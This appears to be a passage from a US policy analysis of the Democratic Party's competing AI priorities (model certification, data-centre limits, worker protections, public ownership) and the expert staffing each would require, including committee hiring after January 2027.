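A candidate's priorities will largely decide which experts get jobs in 2029, and Democrats disagree about what those priorities should be. In January, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a choice between a populist message about workers, billionaires and data centres and an approach friendlier to innovation. Many more politicians have since taken up the issue of severe AI risk, and the party now has at least four possible starting points for AI policy.

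**Severe risk.** Khanna wants a federal agency for AI like those for nuclear power and aviation, with criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification. Pete Buttigieg, Biden's transportation secretary, said that AI "of course" threatens humanity and suggested similar regulation. Murphy wants rules that let research continue safely, well short of the halt Sanders asked for. Eight days after Coxon's resignation, Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026)).

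**Data centres.** Governor Andy Beshear of Kentucky says developers should pay for all their power, pay a fair share of taxes and win the local community's support. Governors Pritzker, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Wes Moore of Maryland have made similar demands, according to Axios. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez went further in March 2026 with a bill to pause construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to regulate AI and its effects on energy and the environment.

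**Jobs.** The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of House Democrats close to the unions, asked the House commission to put workers first. It wanted stronger labour rights and access to collective bargaining, so that employers couldn't use AI to weaken their workers' position.

**Corporate power.** Sanders has proposed a public fund that would own half of each major AI company and hold half of its board seats. The public would receive some of the profits, and the government could block decisions it considered harmful. Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, published a plan for public ownership and control that Janssen (2026), in *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*, considered tougher than Sanders's.

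Many politicians belong in more than one of these groups. Sanders, for example, wants a pause on data centres, protection for workers and cooperation with China on AI safety (Axios (2026)). Pritzker has made demands of data centre developers and called AI a threat to humanity. The positions are compatible in principle, but a new administration has a limited number of appointments and a few months of attention, and each priority requires different people.

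| If the next president starts with | The administration would most need |
|---|---|
| Certifying advanced models | Model testers, security specialists and lawyers who can write licensing rules |
| Data centres | Specialists in electricity, planning and environmental law |
| Jobs | Labour lawyers, economists and people who run training programmes |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Specialists in company law and finance |

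Democrats probably have plenty of people for the second and third rows, because energy and employment are old subjects with established think tanks, university departments and state agencies. The first row is harder to fill. Khanna draws a comparison with nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had well over 2,000 employees in recent years, while the federal AI testing centre's budget would pay for about forty. An AI regulator could start much smaller than the commission, but it would have to stop a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars from releasing its product, and then defend the decision in court.

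If the government used public ownership to prevent AI disasters, it would also need people to test the models. A government director on OpenAI's board would need their findings to know whether a release was dangerous enough to vote against.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will run the committees in both chambers of Congress from January 2027, which gives the party its first large supply of new federal jobs for policy experts since Biden left office. By custom the majority gets about two thirds of a House committee's staff budget, so a party that moves from minority to majority can roughly double its committee staff there. Only a few of these people will work on AI, but that is a large number for such a small field.

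Committee work could also restore some of the AI expertise that a party loses while out of power. A committee chair can demand the testing centre's unpublished reports, call its staff to testify and subpoena a company's internal test results. The companies and the administration may resist, and reading test results is a different skill from running tests. But an aide who reads unpublished evaluations will know more about current models than most think tank fellows can.

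The House commission's members will probably have considerable influence over this work. If Lofgren and Pallone chair the committees where they were the senior Democrats, as usually happens, Lofgren will oversee both NIST and the White House science office. The people the 12 groups objected to would then hire some of the party's AI specialists as well as write its framework. That gives the groups a reason to keep watching the commission, and specialists who worry about severe risk a reason to talk to its members, whatever they think of the members' donors.

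Passing laws will be harder than holding hearings. Democrats will have 56 votes in the Senate, where most bills need 60 to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans. With 258 House seats, they would need 32 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Some Republicans want AI rules, and the Trahan–Beyer appeal had support from both parties. But any strong bill would probably need Trump's signature.

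Spending bills offer a better opportunity, because Congress sets the testing centre's budget and Trump needs the bills to keep the government open. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $50 million would barely change federal spending, but it would pay for substantially more people who know how to test advanced models. Most of them would be career officials under Trump, so Democrats would be funding the training of staff for whoever wins in 2028. That might make the increase easier for Republicans to accept.

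A bill that Trump vetoes can still be useful, because to write it committee staff have to decide who would run a new regulator, which models it would cover and what evidence it would need to block a release. A Democratic president could use that work in 2029, much as Barack Obama took up a health plan that others had spent years developing.

The new jobs could also weaken the think tanks for a while. Committee chairs will want to hire in the winter of 2026–27, just as groups planning for 2028 need people to write detailed plans. A think tank with three AI specialists could lose two of them to Congress. The party as a whole would probably still benefit, because the government would be paying the specialists to gain experience that a think tank can't give them. A 26-year-old who joins the staff of the House science committee in January 2027 could have spent two years overseeing the testing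 centre by the time a new president is looking for people to help run it.
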